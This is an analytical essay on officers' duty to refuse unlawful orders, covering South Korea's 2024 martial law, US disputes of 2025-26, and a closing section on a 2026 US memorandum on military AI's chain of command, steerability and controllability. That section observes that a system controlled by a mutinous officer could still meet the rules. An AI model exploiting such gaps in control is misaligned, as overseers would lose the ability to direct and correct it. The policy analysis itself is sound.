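General Kwak Jong-keun led the Army Special Warfare Command, which also had troops at the Assembly. On 4 February 2025 he told lawmakers that Yoon had ordered him over a secure telephone to "drag out the people inside", according to *Ex-military commanders, ex-spy agency official testify against president* in The Korea Times. 한겨레21 reports that Yoon, in his calls to Lee, suggested that four soldiers could carry each lawmaker out. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, gave Lee a similar instruction.

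Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. Kim Yong-hyun testified that he had told commanders to bring out "yowon", meaning agents or commandos, and that they had misheard it as "euiwon", the word for lawmakers. Kwak replied that no such agents were in the building when he received the call, because his soldiers went in afterwards.

Yoon also argued that he knew the lawmakers could not be removed, because hundreds of civilians were in the building and the troops had already been told to withdraw after the vote. But his last call to Lee ended 26 minutes before the vote, so this cannot explain his calls. He told the Constitutional Court that "nothing happened", but that is no defence if the reason was that officers held back.

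Lee changed his account. At first he reportedly told investigators that Yoon had spoken of "firing guns and breaking down doors" to get the lawmakers out. In February 2025 he admitted to the Constitutional Court that Yoon had called him but would not describe the conversation, and in December 2025, while on trial himself, he recanted his earlier statement. His recantation does not affect Kwak's account or Colonel Cho's evidence that Lee ordered him to remove lawmakers. Lee gave Cho that order six minutes after the last of Yoon's calls, but the timing alone does not prove what Yoon said, because Lee could have been acting on the minister's instruction.

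### Colonel Cho's night

Cho commanded the 1st Security Group, which included two counter-terrorism battalions. At 22:05, before the declaration, Lee told him to treat the call-out as a surprise exercise by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Cho later testified that he had believed this because an inspection the week before had found weaknesses. After the declaration he sent troops to the Assembly on Lee's orders. By the time Lee told him to remove the lawmakers, fifteen soldiers of his 35th Special Mission Battalion had climbed the wall into the grounds.

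Cho told Lee that he understood. About a minute later he called back and asked Lee to reconsider, suggesting that his unit could not do this alone and that Lee should talk to Kwak. Cho told prosecutors on 9 December 2024 that although he did not know the law, he had clearly felt that he should not do it.

Lee then changed the order. Kwak's soldiers were to bring the lawmakers out, while Cho's cleared a path for them through the people blocking the entrance. Cho passed this version on to the fifteen soldiers. He testified to a military court in September 2025 that he had never given them the original order. His call to Lee thus kept his soldiers from removing lawmakers themselves, but he still ordered them to help.

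The soldiers who stopped at Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands, belonged to Cho's other battalion. Their leader told investigators on 24 December 2024 that Cho had called at about 01:20. According to the leader, Cho found the situation strange, thought they should not enter the Assembly, and told them to park nearby and wait.

Prosecutors later found evidence that Cho had given a very different instruction. *‘체포 지시 폭로’ 홍장원·‘서강대교 회군’ 조성현…내란 혐의로 재판행* (정, 2026) dates it to about 01:04. According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, Cho told the units at the bridge to leave their firearms and blank rounds in the vehicles, take their batons and "remove people from inside the National Assembly". This need not contradict his testimony, which concerned the fifteen soldiers already in the grounds. But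 if the evidence is right, he gave the soldiers at the bridge the task he had withheld from those inside, and withdrew it about a quarter of an hour later.

The halt at the bridge made Cho famous, but if these times are right, it came eighteen minutes after the vote, too late to protect it. It did keep fifty soldiers away from a hostile crowd and from lawmakers who were still waiting for Yoon to comply. His call back to Lee at about 00:43 mattered more for the vote, because the fifteen soldiers were already close to the building and the lawmakers had not finished assembling.

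### Officers who objected openly

Other officers stated their objections. The head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, General Yeo In-hyung, ordered troops to seize the servers of the National Election Commission, where President Yoon suspected fraud. The command's legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues objected. According to Won, she said the seizure would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act, and that a search required a specific criminal allegation. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, advised that martial law was unconstitutional and that an order to set up a joint command post with the police was therefore illegal. The 1st Corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

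These two were lawyers whose job was to give their commanders such advice, and neither commanded soldiers that night. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki did command soldiers, and he responded passively to an order to drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens. No soldier fired at a citizen. Kim explained himself only later, telling the impeachment trial that soldiers owe obedience when their mission is to defend the country and its people.

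### The judgments

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The court accepted Colonel Cho's account of Lee's order as fact. It said the Assembly was able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The court does not, however, decide whether individual officers committed crimes.

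In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He appealed, and the appellate court was still considering the case in late September. On 4 December, Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) still listed the insurrection sentence as life. The reduction in its title came in a separate case, in which the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's 30-year term for sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors described the drone operation as an attempt to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

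On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five former commanders for their roles in the insurrection.

| Officer | Post in December 2024 | Years sought | Years imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defense Counterintelligence Command | 30 | 18 |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense Command | 30 | 15 |
| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence Command | 20 | 12 |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 25 | 10 |
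| Kwak Jong-keun | Army Special Warfare Command | 20 | 9 |

The judges found that the five had "abandoned the military's political neutrality". Yeo received the longest term because he had tried to arrest politicians, including Lee Jae Myung, then the opposition leader and now the president. The judges also found that Yeo had learned of the declaration's illegal purpose in earlier meetings with Yoon and the defence minister. Park, who held the highest title that night, received a little over half Yeo's term.

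Officers further down the chain of command went to prison too. In August 2026 the same court sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, who had led the 707th Special Mission Group at the Assembly, to twelve years. It gave other officers at least five years and acquitted some, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *'내란 가담' 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026). In October a court acquitted two former generals whom prosecutors had accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant hours before the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026).

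On 19 November 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court explained what prosecutors must prove against someone below the president. The defendant, Han Duck-soo, had been Yoon's prime minister, and an appeals court had sentenced him to fifteen years. The justices treated martial law as unconstitutional in itself, but required strict proof that Han personally intended "to subvert the constitutional order", according to The New Indian Express' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026). They found too little evidence of this intent in his proposal to convene ministers before the declaration, and overturned the conviction based on it. They upheld another conviction for his actions after the declaration, which included seeking ministers' signatures and discussing a blockade of parliament. The High Court must retry the case.

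An officer's guilt therefore depends on what the officer knew and intended when acting, as well as on whether the operation was illegal. Two special prosecutors have disagreed about what Colonel Cho knew and intended.

### Medal and indictment

The special prosecutor Cho Eun-suk, who brought the case against the five commanders, decided not to charge Colonel Cho. In September 2025 the defence ministry gave the colonel a state decoration for refusing illegal orders from the start of martial law. He declined a special promotion to brigadier general. President Lee Jae Myung visited him in March 2026 to praise him.

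In June 2026 Kwon Chang-young, a special prosecutor appointed to investigate what earlier inquiries had left open, made the colonel a suspect. Kwon indicted him on 19 August for performing important duties in an insurrection. Kwon also charged Hong Jang-won, the former deputy intelligence chief, who had testified that Yoon told him to help arrest politicians. Both men are important witnesses against Yoon, and the charges give his lawyers a new reason to attack their credibility.

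In Cho Eun-suk's view, the colonel responded passively to Lee's orders and eventually refused them. Cho credits him with stopping his troops at the bridge, which quickly ended an unlawful situation he had created and contributed decisively to the early end of martial law, while other commanders simply carried out their unlawful orders. This explanation excuses the colonel without claiming that he did nothing wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's view that he had refused from the outset.

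In the account by Kwon's team, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the colonel assembled a special task force before the declaration, told his troops to carry blank ammunition and sent them towards the Assembly with batons, although he knew there was no terrorist threat. Even after Lee told him to remove lawmakers, he did not immediately order his soldiers to withdraw. Kwon considers the halt at the bridge a precaution to avoid clashes with civilians while troops were on the move, not an attempt to stop martial law.

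To convict, the court must also find that the colonel shared the purpose of paralysing the Assembly. Kwon argues that it is enough if the colonel realised this might be the purpose and accepted it. The colonel had learned of Yoon's televised address, in which Yoon complained about the opposition and described no emergency that could justify martial law. Kwon's team argues that any citizen could have seen that Yoon was abusing his powers, and that a commander responsible for defending Seoul should have found out what was happening at the Assembly before sending troops there.

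The colonel says in his defence that he thought he was taking part in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and was deliberately passive. He told prosecutors that the threat from North Korea had seemed so ordinary that he had sent two of his units to train in Gangwon province. That makes it more plausible that he believed it was an exercise before Yoon declared martial law at 22:27, but it also shows he knew of no emergency that could justify the declaration.

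The charge against the colonel looks weakest for the initial deployment, when he had Lee's explanation and little time to check it. It is much stronger for the baton order, if he gave it as described, because by 01:04 Lee had told him to remove lawmakers and he could hardly still have thought this was a drill. His best evidence is another officer's account of the call at 01:20, in which the officer remembered him saying that the soldiers should not enter the Assembly. The officer gave prosecutors this account three weeks after the event, long before the colonel was decorated or charged. The Supreme Court's insistence on strict proof in Han's case probably helps him, particularly over the deployment.

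Choi Jung-hak, a law professor interviewed by 한겨레21, doubts that holding soldiers back should have spared the colonel from investigation altogether. Choi cites a Supreme Court precedent that subordinates must not follow a superior's illegal order, set in the case of Park Jong-chul, a student whom police tortured to death in 1987. Choi thinks judges can still consider the colonel's later conduct when deciding how much to blame him.

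The trial opened on 12 November 2026. According to *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판…法, 종합특검에 "부동의 진술조서 현출 안 돼" 지적* (박, 2026), the judges criticised Kwon's team for presenting witness statements that the defence had not accepted as evidence.

### Delay or refusal

An officer who delays keeps command of the troops. If Colonel Cho had told Lee at 00:42 that he refused, Lee could have dismissed him or phoned his battalion commanders directly, and one of them might have obeyed. Cho got the order changed without losing his post by raising a practical difficulty.

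But an officer who delays looks obedient, as he intends. Kwon's team reportedly has evidence that the colonel told someone on the telephone, probably Lee, that he would "continue the operation". He could have said this whether he was hiding his reluctance or carrying out the order willingly. The fifteen soldiers in the Assembly grounds could not see his doubts either, because all he had given them was an order to clear a path.

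Colonel Kim refused the helicopters nineteen minutes after the declaration, when Yoon still seemed likely to succeed. This timing counts against the explanation agency theory would give for his caution, that he was waiting to see who would be able to punish him.

By 00:42, Cho's better course was probably to refuse openly. The order to carry lawmakers out of parliament was plainly illegal, even to a colonel who said he did not know the law. Lee would have needed time to find someone else to carry it out, and the vote was only twenty minutes away, though Cho could not have known that. Refusing would also have made clear which side he was on. At the very least, he could have ordered the fifteen soldiers out of the grounds when he rang Lee back.

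The prosecution may discourage commanders from calling back troops they have already sent on an unlawful mission. If a commander who begins to doubt the mission faces the same punishment for turning back as for going on, the safest course may be to make sure it succeeds. Cho Eun-suk's decision gave officers in that position a strong reason to stop. A conviction with a much lighter sentence would preserve some of that incentive without suggesting that sending the troops was lawful.

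### Changing the rules

On 3 July 2025 the Assembly amended the law on martial law. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly without approval, and the Speaker must agree before they interfere in its proceedings, according to Arise News' *South Korea Revises Martial Law Rules After Yoon's Controversial Decree*. An officer ordered there now only has to check whether the entry was approved, much as American officers in 1867 only had to check whether an order had come through General Grant. Under this rule, Colonel Cho could have made that check without judging Yoon's reasons for martial law.

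A general right to refuse unlawful orders has proved more contentious. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back and nine other lawmakers proposed rewriting article 25 of the law on military service, which requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. Their version would require soldiers to follow only "legitimate orders" and let them refuse a "clearly unlawful" one without harm to their careers, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. In November 2025, Yoo Yong-won, an opposition member of the Assembly's defence committee, objected that this could undermine the system of command, Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine* reported.

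Under the proposed wording, a soldier given an order that is unlawful but not clearly so would have no duty to follow it and no protection for refusing. The order to deploy on 3 December may not have looked clearly unlawful to a colonel who had just heard that it was an exercise.

In June 2026 the ministry was still considering how to handle doubtful orders. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026) describes a system in which a soldier would first object, so that someone could assess the order's legality, and could refuse only in certain cases. Such a procedure would have given the colonel's call to Lee a legal status and perhaps a written record. But it would have to work very quickly, because only twenty minutes passed between Lee's order and the vote. An objection sent up the chain of command that night would also have reached the defence minister,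 who was giving the same order.

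## Washington, 2025 to 2026: lawmakers, presidents and the duty to refuse

US prosecutors tried to charge six members of Congress who had told American troops that they had the right to refuse illegal orders. South Korean lawmakers were debating at the time whether to write such a right into their own law. Three months after the six members addressed the troops, the United States went to war with Iran without a vote of Congress, and officers had to carry out orders whose legality was seriously disputed.

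### The lawmakers' video

The six were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan, according to the website Legis1. All were Democrats who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies. In a November 2025 video addressed to people still serving, Kelly said, "You can refuse illegal orders", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026). His statement was correct and even cautious, since a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. The video did not identify any order the lawmakers considered illegal.

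President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death" on his social network, Truth Social. Military law allows the death penalty for sedition, but it defines the offence as joining with others in revolt, violence or disturbance to overthrow lawful civil authority. Prosecutors nevertheless asked a grand jury to indict the lawmakers. The jurors declined, according to a headline in KOAA's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Mark Kelly*. Grand juries rarely refuse to indict, because they normally hear only the prosecution's side.

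Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had another way to punish Kelly, a retired Navy captain with a military pension, because career officers remain subject to military law after they retire. In a letter of censure on 5 January 2026, Hegseth called for a review of Kelly's retired rank and pay and threatened prosecution if he kept making such statements. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists the statements Hegseth objected to, which included the video and Kelly's criticism of the National Guard deployments, the strikes on suspected drug boats and the dismissal of admirals and generals.

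Kelly sued a week later. Hegseth relied on the doctrine that service members have weaker free speech rights because the military depends on obedience and discipline, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon refused to apply that doctrine to a retired officer serving in the Senate. He blocked the punishment while the case continued and found that officials had "threatened the constitutional liberties of millions of military retirees". Hegseth responded online that "Sedition is sedition", and the government appealed on 24 February, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026).

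Two of the three appeals judges seemed to favour Kelly at the 7 May hearing, Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported. One of them, Florence Pan, asked whether retired officers really had to give up what they had earned to say "Don't obey illegal orders". The government's lawyer replied that officers who want none of the obligations of military membership "must give up the benefits". The appeal matters more for other retirees than Leon's decision does. That decision may persuade other judges but does not bind them, the law professor Eugene Volokh told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*.

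The government's argument that Kelly was advising troops to disobey lawful orders is stronger than the charge of sedition. It infers this from the video and his later criticism of particular operations. A sergeant who heard a senator say that troops may refuse illegal orders, and then heard him criticise the boat strikes, might well conclude that troops may refuse to take part in them. If the sergeant then refused, a court-martial would presume that the order was lawful, and Kelly's opinion would be no defence.

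But under the same reasoning, a retired officer in Congress could not both explain the law on military orders and criticise a military operation in the same year. Kelly sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose work includes judging whether operations are lawful. If the defense secretary could reduce the pension of a senator who criticised him, the executive would be disciplining a member of the body meant to oversee it.

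### A war without a vote, and a vote without force

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Four days later, Rachel VanLandingham, a retired Air Force lawyer who teaches at Southwestern Law School, wrote in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* (2026) that the war was unconstitutional because Congress had played no part in launching it. She traces the problem back at least to 1900, when President William McKinley sent troops to China during the Boxer Rebellion without asking Congress.

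A more recent precedent came only weeks earlier, in January 2026, when US forces invaded Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, also without authorisation. The administration admitted that this was war, but the Justice Department maintained that it was not "war in a constitutional sense". Earlier administrations had used similar reasoning, and Congress had continued to fund the operations. VanLandingham points out that such a legal opinion makes orders look lawful and therefore very hard for officers to disobey.

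In June both houses of Congress voted to order US troops out of the war with Iran, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. The resolution did not have the force of law, and American troops were still suffering casualties months later, according to *Hold Fast*, a guide to presidential power from a group of former national security officials (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026).

Eighteen months earlier, a vote of South Korea's National Assembly had constitutionally obliged the president to end martial law. The US Constitution has no such provision for ending a war. Congress tried to create one in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which lets both houses direct a withdrawal without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law, because Congress can change legal rights and duties only through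 a measure it presents to the president. Most lawyers have since assumed that such a withdrawal vote cannot bind him. If Congress had instead sent Trump a binding resolution and he had vetoed it, as he did in 2020, the June majorities would have fallen 67 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him in the House and 16 short in the Senate.

An officer who doubted the war had a better legal argument under the War Powers Resolution, a statute whose sixty-day limit would ordinarily have run out at the beginning of May. The argument resembles the one that defeated Captain Little, whose orders went further than an act of Congress allowed. But Little had seized a ship whose owner could sue him, and judges were willing to decide what the act meant. Executive lawyers have often read "hostilities" narrowly enough to avoid the limit, and courts have rarely been willing to correct them.

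In 2016 Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer serving in Kuwait, sued President Obama, arguing that Congress had not authorised the campaign against Islamic State. Smith supported the campaign and continued to do his job. The federal court in Washington dismissed the case, and VanLandingham quotes its view that there is "no right, let alone a duty, to disobey military orders" merely because one questions Congress's authorisation.

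She also explains why an unconstitutional war does not by itself trigger the duty to refuse. The law on how armies fight is separate from the law on whether they may go to war. A pilot who bombs an Iranian barracks is therefore lawfully killing enemy soldiers, even if the president had no right to start the war. The pilot commits a crime only if the attack itself is criminal, such as an attack on prisoners. An order to join an unauthorised war, even if unlawful, therefore differs from the order Lieutenant Calley claimed to have followed at My Lai.

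### The officers who left

Senior officers can object before an order goes out, but those who served under Hegseth had reasons to be careful. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, and Hegseth announced that he would replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. On 30 September 2025 Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that those whose hearts sank at his plans should "do the honorable thing and resign". In 2026 he reportedly forced out Colonel Dave Butler, General Milley's former spokesman.

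Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded US forces in Latin America, announced his retirement in the autumn of 2025. VanLandingham, who considers the boat strikes unlawful, notes reports linking his retirement to his concerns about them and praises his courage. Holsey's departure avoided personal complicity, but the strikes continued under other commanders. He did not publicly explain his reasons, so Congress could not use them.

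Presidents are entitled to choose their generals, but fear of dismissal discourages officers from giving honest legal advice as much as it discourages them from disobeying. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. In agency theory terms, a principal who punishes every objection gets less shirking but also less information, including warnings that an order may be illegal.

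In *Can We Do This?*, Maurer (2026) discusses remarks by Brown's successor, General Dan Caine, on the chairman's role. Maurer accepts that people can reasonably debate how far a chairman should advise on whether the country ought to do something, but not whether the chairman should advise on its legality. On that view, a chairman who gives only military options and leaves the law to others is neglecting part of the job, even if the president would prefer it that way.

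### Whose job is it to stop a doubtful war?

An officer whose advice the president rejects must still decide what to do. In *Who Checks the President?*, Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people should check contentious policies, not the military. The best argument for this is that nobody elected the generals. If a general could block a war that most voters oppose, the next general could use the same power to block a war, or a peace, that most voters want. Officers also see only part of what a president knows, which was one of Justice Story's reasons for ruling in 1827 that subordinates could not review the president's decisions.

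There is some evidence that officers already use their discretion too freely. According to Shulkitas's *The Discipline of Refusal* (2026), Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that officers were increasingly willing to pick and choose among lawful orders. If they are right, encouraging officers to think harder about which orders deserve obedience would make the problem worse, because officers who want to resist a policy can always describe their objection as constitutional.

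In 2026, however, the military did not resist the Venezuelan operation, VanLandingham observes, and she saw no senior commander hold back from the first strikes on Iran. Officers may choose which orders to follow on withdrawals, budgets and personnel policy, where delay is easy and hard to detect, and still carry out an order to attack. The two kinds of behaviour call for different remedies, since closer supervision of generals who delay would do nothing to stop an unauthorised war.

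The other weakness in leaving the matter to institutions is that they work better in some cases than in others. They worked fairly well for the National Guard, as The Steady State and Curlee note, because the Supreme Court was willing to stop the deployment to Chicago. Over Iran, courts were unlikely to rule and Congress's vote had no legal effect. Congress could still refuse to pay for the war, which would be much harder to ignore. A bill cutting off funds would also face a veto, but Congress could avoid that by not approving the money in the first place.

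VanLandingham largely agrees with Rasmussen and Kwan that Congress should act. She thinks Congress has left the military as a "firewall made of parchment" between itself and the White House, and that this damages civilian control. When one party calls an order unlawful and the other defends it, both obeying and disobeying start to look partisan. She wants Congress to use its control of funding, pass veto-proof laws against attacking allies, and narrow the authorisation for war it gave after the September 2001 attacks.

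She disagrees with them about what should happen if Congress does none of this. She argues that ordinary troops should then carry out operational orders, but that the most senior commanders should pause before passing on an order to begin an illegal war. These commanders are close to the civilians who make the decision, they understand its legal basis better than a captain can, and they have time, because a large invasion takes weeks to prepare. She also cites the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, which treated waging aggressive war as a crime of leaders and not of the soldiers under them.

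The comparison with Nuremberg supports putting the responsibility on the top ranks, but it gives them no test for deciding when a president needed Congress's permission. Aggression is an offence against international law, and whether a war is aggressive does not depend on whether Congress approved it. The United States has also not made aggression a crime in its own law.

VanLandingham's pause could be either advising or interposing, depending on what the commander does. A combatant commander who asks for a written legal opinion, tells the defense secretary that the order seems to need a vote of Congress, and asks the president to confirm it is still advising. A commander who holds a confirmed order until Congress votes is interposing, as Schlesinger would have been if he had made the chiefs wait for his approval. Interposing is especially hard to justify while Congress keeps funding the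 forces concerned, since the commander would be enforcing a power that Congress has chosen not to use. VanLandingham thinks generals run less personal risk than their subordinates when they object. That may be true of courts-martial, but Milley and Kelly both found that a defense secretary can still act against an officer who has retired.

### Putting the objection in writing

Shulkitas makes a more modest proposal for officers who think a lawful order threatens the constitution. He starts from what the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele calls "autocratic legalism", in which a government weakens constitutional limits through steps that are each legal. The duty to refuse does not address this kind of damage. An emergency declaration may rest on a real statute, and a loyalty test may look like a routine transfer. The political scientist Carrie Lee, whom he also cites, finds that professional ethics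 no longer offers answers when such orders may be ruled lawful.

Shulkitas calls his answer deliberative friction. An officer with a credible constitutional concern sends the commander a memorandum and copies it to an inspector general, who investigates complaints inside the forces. The commander still decides whether the order goes ahead. If it does, the officer carries it out, and the memorandum stays on file under the officer's name. Federal law already bars reprisals for lawful communications with inspectors general and members of Congress. Shulkitas wants to add a formal process in which commanders must respond, inspectors general must keep the records and Congress can examine them.

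The main advantage is that an inspector general can combine separate reports. A personnel officer might notice that three colleagues who testified to a congressional committee were all suddenly transferred, which could be coincidence. If officers at nine other bases report the same thing, an inspector general who has all ten memoranda can see a pattern that none of the officers could have proved alone.

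Shulkitas tests his duty against a case in which the objecting officer is wrong. In the same example, suppose the three colleagues had simply reached the end of their normal postings, and their commander has a schedule drawn up a year before they testified. The commander attaches the schedule to the memorandum, the transfers go ahead on time, and the officer's mistake has wasted an afternoon's work. If the officer had refused to process the transfers, the same mistake would have disrupted three units and overridden the commander's decision. Because the procedure works even when the objector is mistaken, it is much safer than one that depends on officers judging correctly.

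The drawback is that the procedure stops nothing. If the transfers were a punishment, the witnesses would be gone before anyone compared the ten memoranda. Soldiers following this rule at the National Assembly in Seoul would have filed a memorandum and gone in, although Shulkitas could answer that an order to remove lawmakers was plainly illegal and therefore fell under the ordinary duty to refuse. His procedure is much better suited to harm that builds slowly, such as through a long series of appointments, than to a crisis decided in one night.

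It also relies on inspectors general, whom the executive can replace. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen inspectors general elsewhere in the government. Sending copies to Congress would be a useful safeguard, and existing law allows officers to do so.

Deciding what deserves a memorandum may be the hardest part. Shulkitas defines constitutional corrosion as using lawful discretion to disable or bypass an institution's independent function, or to turn loyalty to the constitution into loyalty to a person or party. He excludes cases where one branch merely loses a contest with another. The Iran war could fit either description. Congress voted and lost, which is ordinary politics, but it lost because the president had bypassed its constitutional power to declare war. Officers would probably classify the dispute according to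 what they already thought of the president, so readers might learn more from the memoranda about the officer corps's politics than about threats to the constitution. Even so, civilians can assess signed objections more easily than the quiet delay that Brooks, Golby and Urben complain about.

### When the president cannot be prosecuted

The Supreme Court made the question more urgent in *Trump v. United States* (2024). It held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson warned in dissent that a president might now have a political rival killed, or stage a coup, without facing criminal charges. Ghiotto asks what other checks would stop a president from using the military for such crimes, and argues that in principle the military itself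 should be the final check.

The ruling protects the president but does not make the order lawful, so a soldier's legal duties are unchanged. A soldier who kills a politician on a president's instructions still commits murder. The ruling does change who can be punished, since the people who carry out a criminal order may now face trial while the president who gave it does not.

A president could reduce that difference by promising pardons to those who obey. Pardons cover federal crimes, including offences tried by court-martial, but not state crimes. A soldier with such a promise who killed someone in Illinois could still face state prosecution, but one who killed someone abroad would have much less to fear. Biden's pardon protected Milley, who was accused of obstructing a president, but presidents can also pardon officers who help them break the law.

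One can exaggerate how much the ruling changed. No former president had faced criminal charges before 2023, so fear of prosecution can hardly have been the main thing that kept earlier presidents from misusing the army. Congress can still impeach a president, and an immune president still needs other people to carry out his orders. Ghiotto's view is also compatible with that of Rasmussen and Kwan for the crimes the dissenting justices described, because a soldier who refuses to murder a politician is obeying military law, not checking a contentious policy. The ruling makes more difference to orders that are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, such as an order to use troops against a protest based on a doubtful legal opinion. The soldier then has no clear duty to refuse, and the president has less reason than before to worry whether the opinion is correct.

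### A safe harbour for senior officers

Maurer (2025) proposes a statutory safe harbour that would protect only senior officers, and only when they defy certain orders to use force inside the United States. Today a general who refuses such an order risks their career, and possibly a prison sentence, depending on what a judge later decides.

The strongest argument for a safe harbour is how officers behave without one. Colonel Cho in Seoul had good reason to hide his reluctance. An officer who knows that the law protects an honest refusal can say no immediately, give reasons and let the civilians respond. Congress would write the conditions in advance, so the officer would also be relying on a rule made by elected officials. That is a considerable advantage over Dehn's defence of necessity, which leaves the officer to decide alone whether the danger is great enough.

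Maurer's article also takes up a warning from the political scientist Samuel Finer, who argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that highly professional officers may come to see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in power, and that this can lead them to intervene. A law that praises or protects refusal could encourage the same belief. Restricting such a law to a few ranks and to force used at home limits the danger, but the officers it covers are also the ones with the most power to obstruct a president.

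If the law protected every sincere refusal, generals could obstruct lawful orders without risk, but protecting only refusals that a court later upheld would add little to the present rule that nobody has to obey an unlawful order. A useful law would have to protect some mistakes, such as those a reasonable officer could make after taking legal advice and telling the president openly. It would also have to specify what happens to the order in the meantime. A president could still move the general to another post and give the order to a successor, as Johnson did with Sheridan. The first general's refusal would then have gained some time, and the successor, Congress and any judge asked to intervene would know that an experienced commander thought the order illegal.

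## What US rules of 2026 say about whose orders military AI follows

When a general refuses an order and a successor accepts it, staff officers still have to turn the order into plans, target lists and messages. AI systems now do some of that work in the US armed forces. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that sets out how the national security agencies are to adopt them. Its main aim is to speed up their use, but it also contains the closest thing the United States has to a rule on whose orders military AI follows.

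### What AI does in the forces today

No US force is close to being AI-run. Systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT analyse data and help troops identify likely targets, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The pace alone does not prove that the checks were poor, because separate teams can check many targets at once. But US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military facility. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI may identify targets faster than humans can check them (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

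People still decide to begin operations and give the orders. No known US system judges whether to pass on a president's order. Even some office work is at the trial stage. In October the Pentagon was only starting a pilot programme to have AI manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to move faster and called in January for an "AI-first" force. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June memorandum.

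### A chain of individuals with a lawful objective

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority and control to achieve "a lawful objective". The definition matters mainly because the memorandum requires Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that the AI systems the forces adopt "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

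The word "individuals" implies that only people can be part of the chain of command. An AI system may draft a plan or carry a message, but on this wording it cannot hold a command or give an order on its own authority.

The lawfulness requirement is weaker than it looks because it applies to the objective, not the order. Captain Little's orders in 1799 served a lawful objective, since Congress had prohibited trade with France, but the instruction to seize ships leaving French ports was unlawful. A system that checked only the objective would have helped Little capture the *Flying Fish*. The memorandum also does not specify who judges whether an objective is lawful. The executive's own lawyers would probably do so in practice, and they reportedly concluded in 2025 that the sixty-day limit in the War Powers Resolution did not cover the boat strikes.

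The phrase "properly designated" assumes it is already settled who holds each office. In Moscow in 1993, the Constitutional Court and the defense ministry supported different presidents. In Oregon in 2025, whether the governor or the president commanded 200 soldiers depended on whether the call-up was valid, and the trial judge took almost six weeks to issue her final ruling. The memorandum has no instructions for what a system should do during such a dispute, though several proposals for AI-run forces try to provide them. Without such instructions, software will usually obey whoever holds an account with the right permissions. Officers behaved in much the same way in 1991 when they gave up Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase on their headquarters' instructions.

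### Steerable by whom?

The memorandum requires military AI to be steerable and controllable. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. Neither definition specifies whose objectives the system should pursue or who should correct it, so a system controlled by a mutinous officer could meet both requirements.

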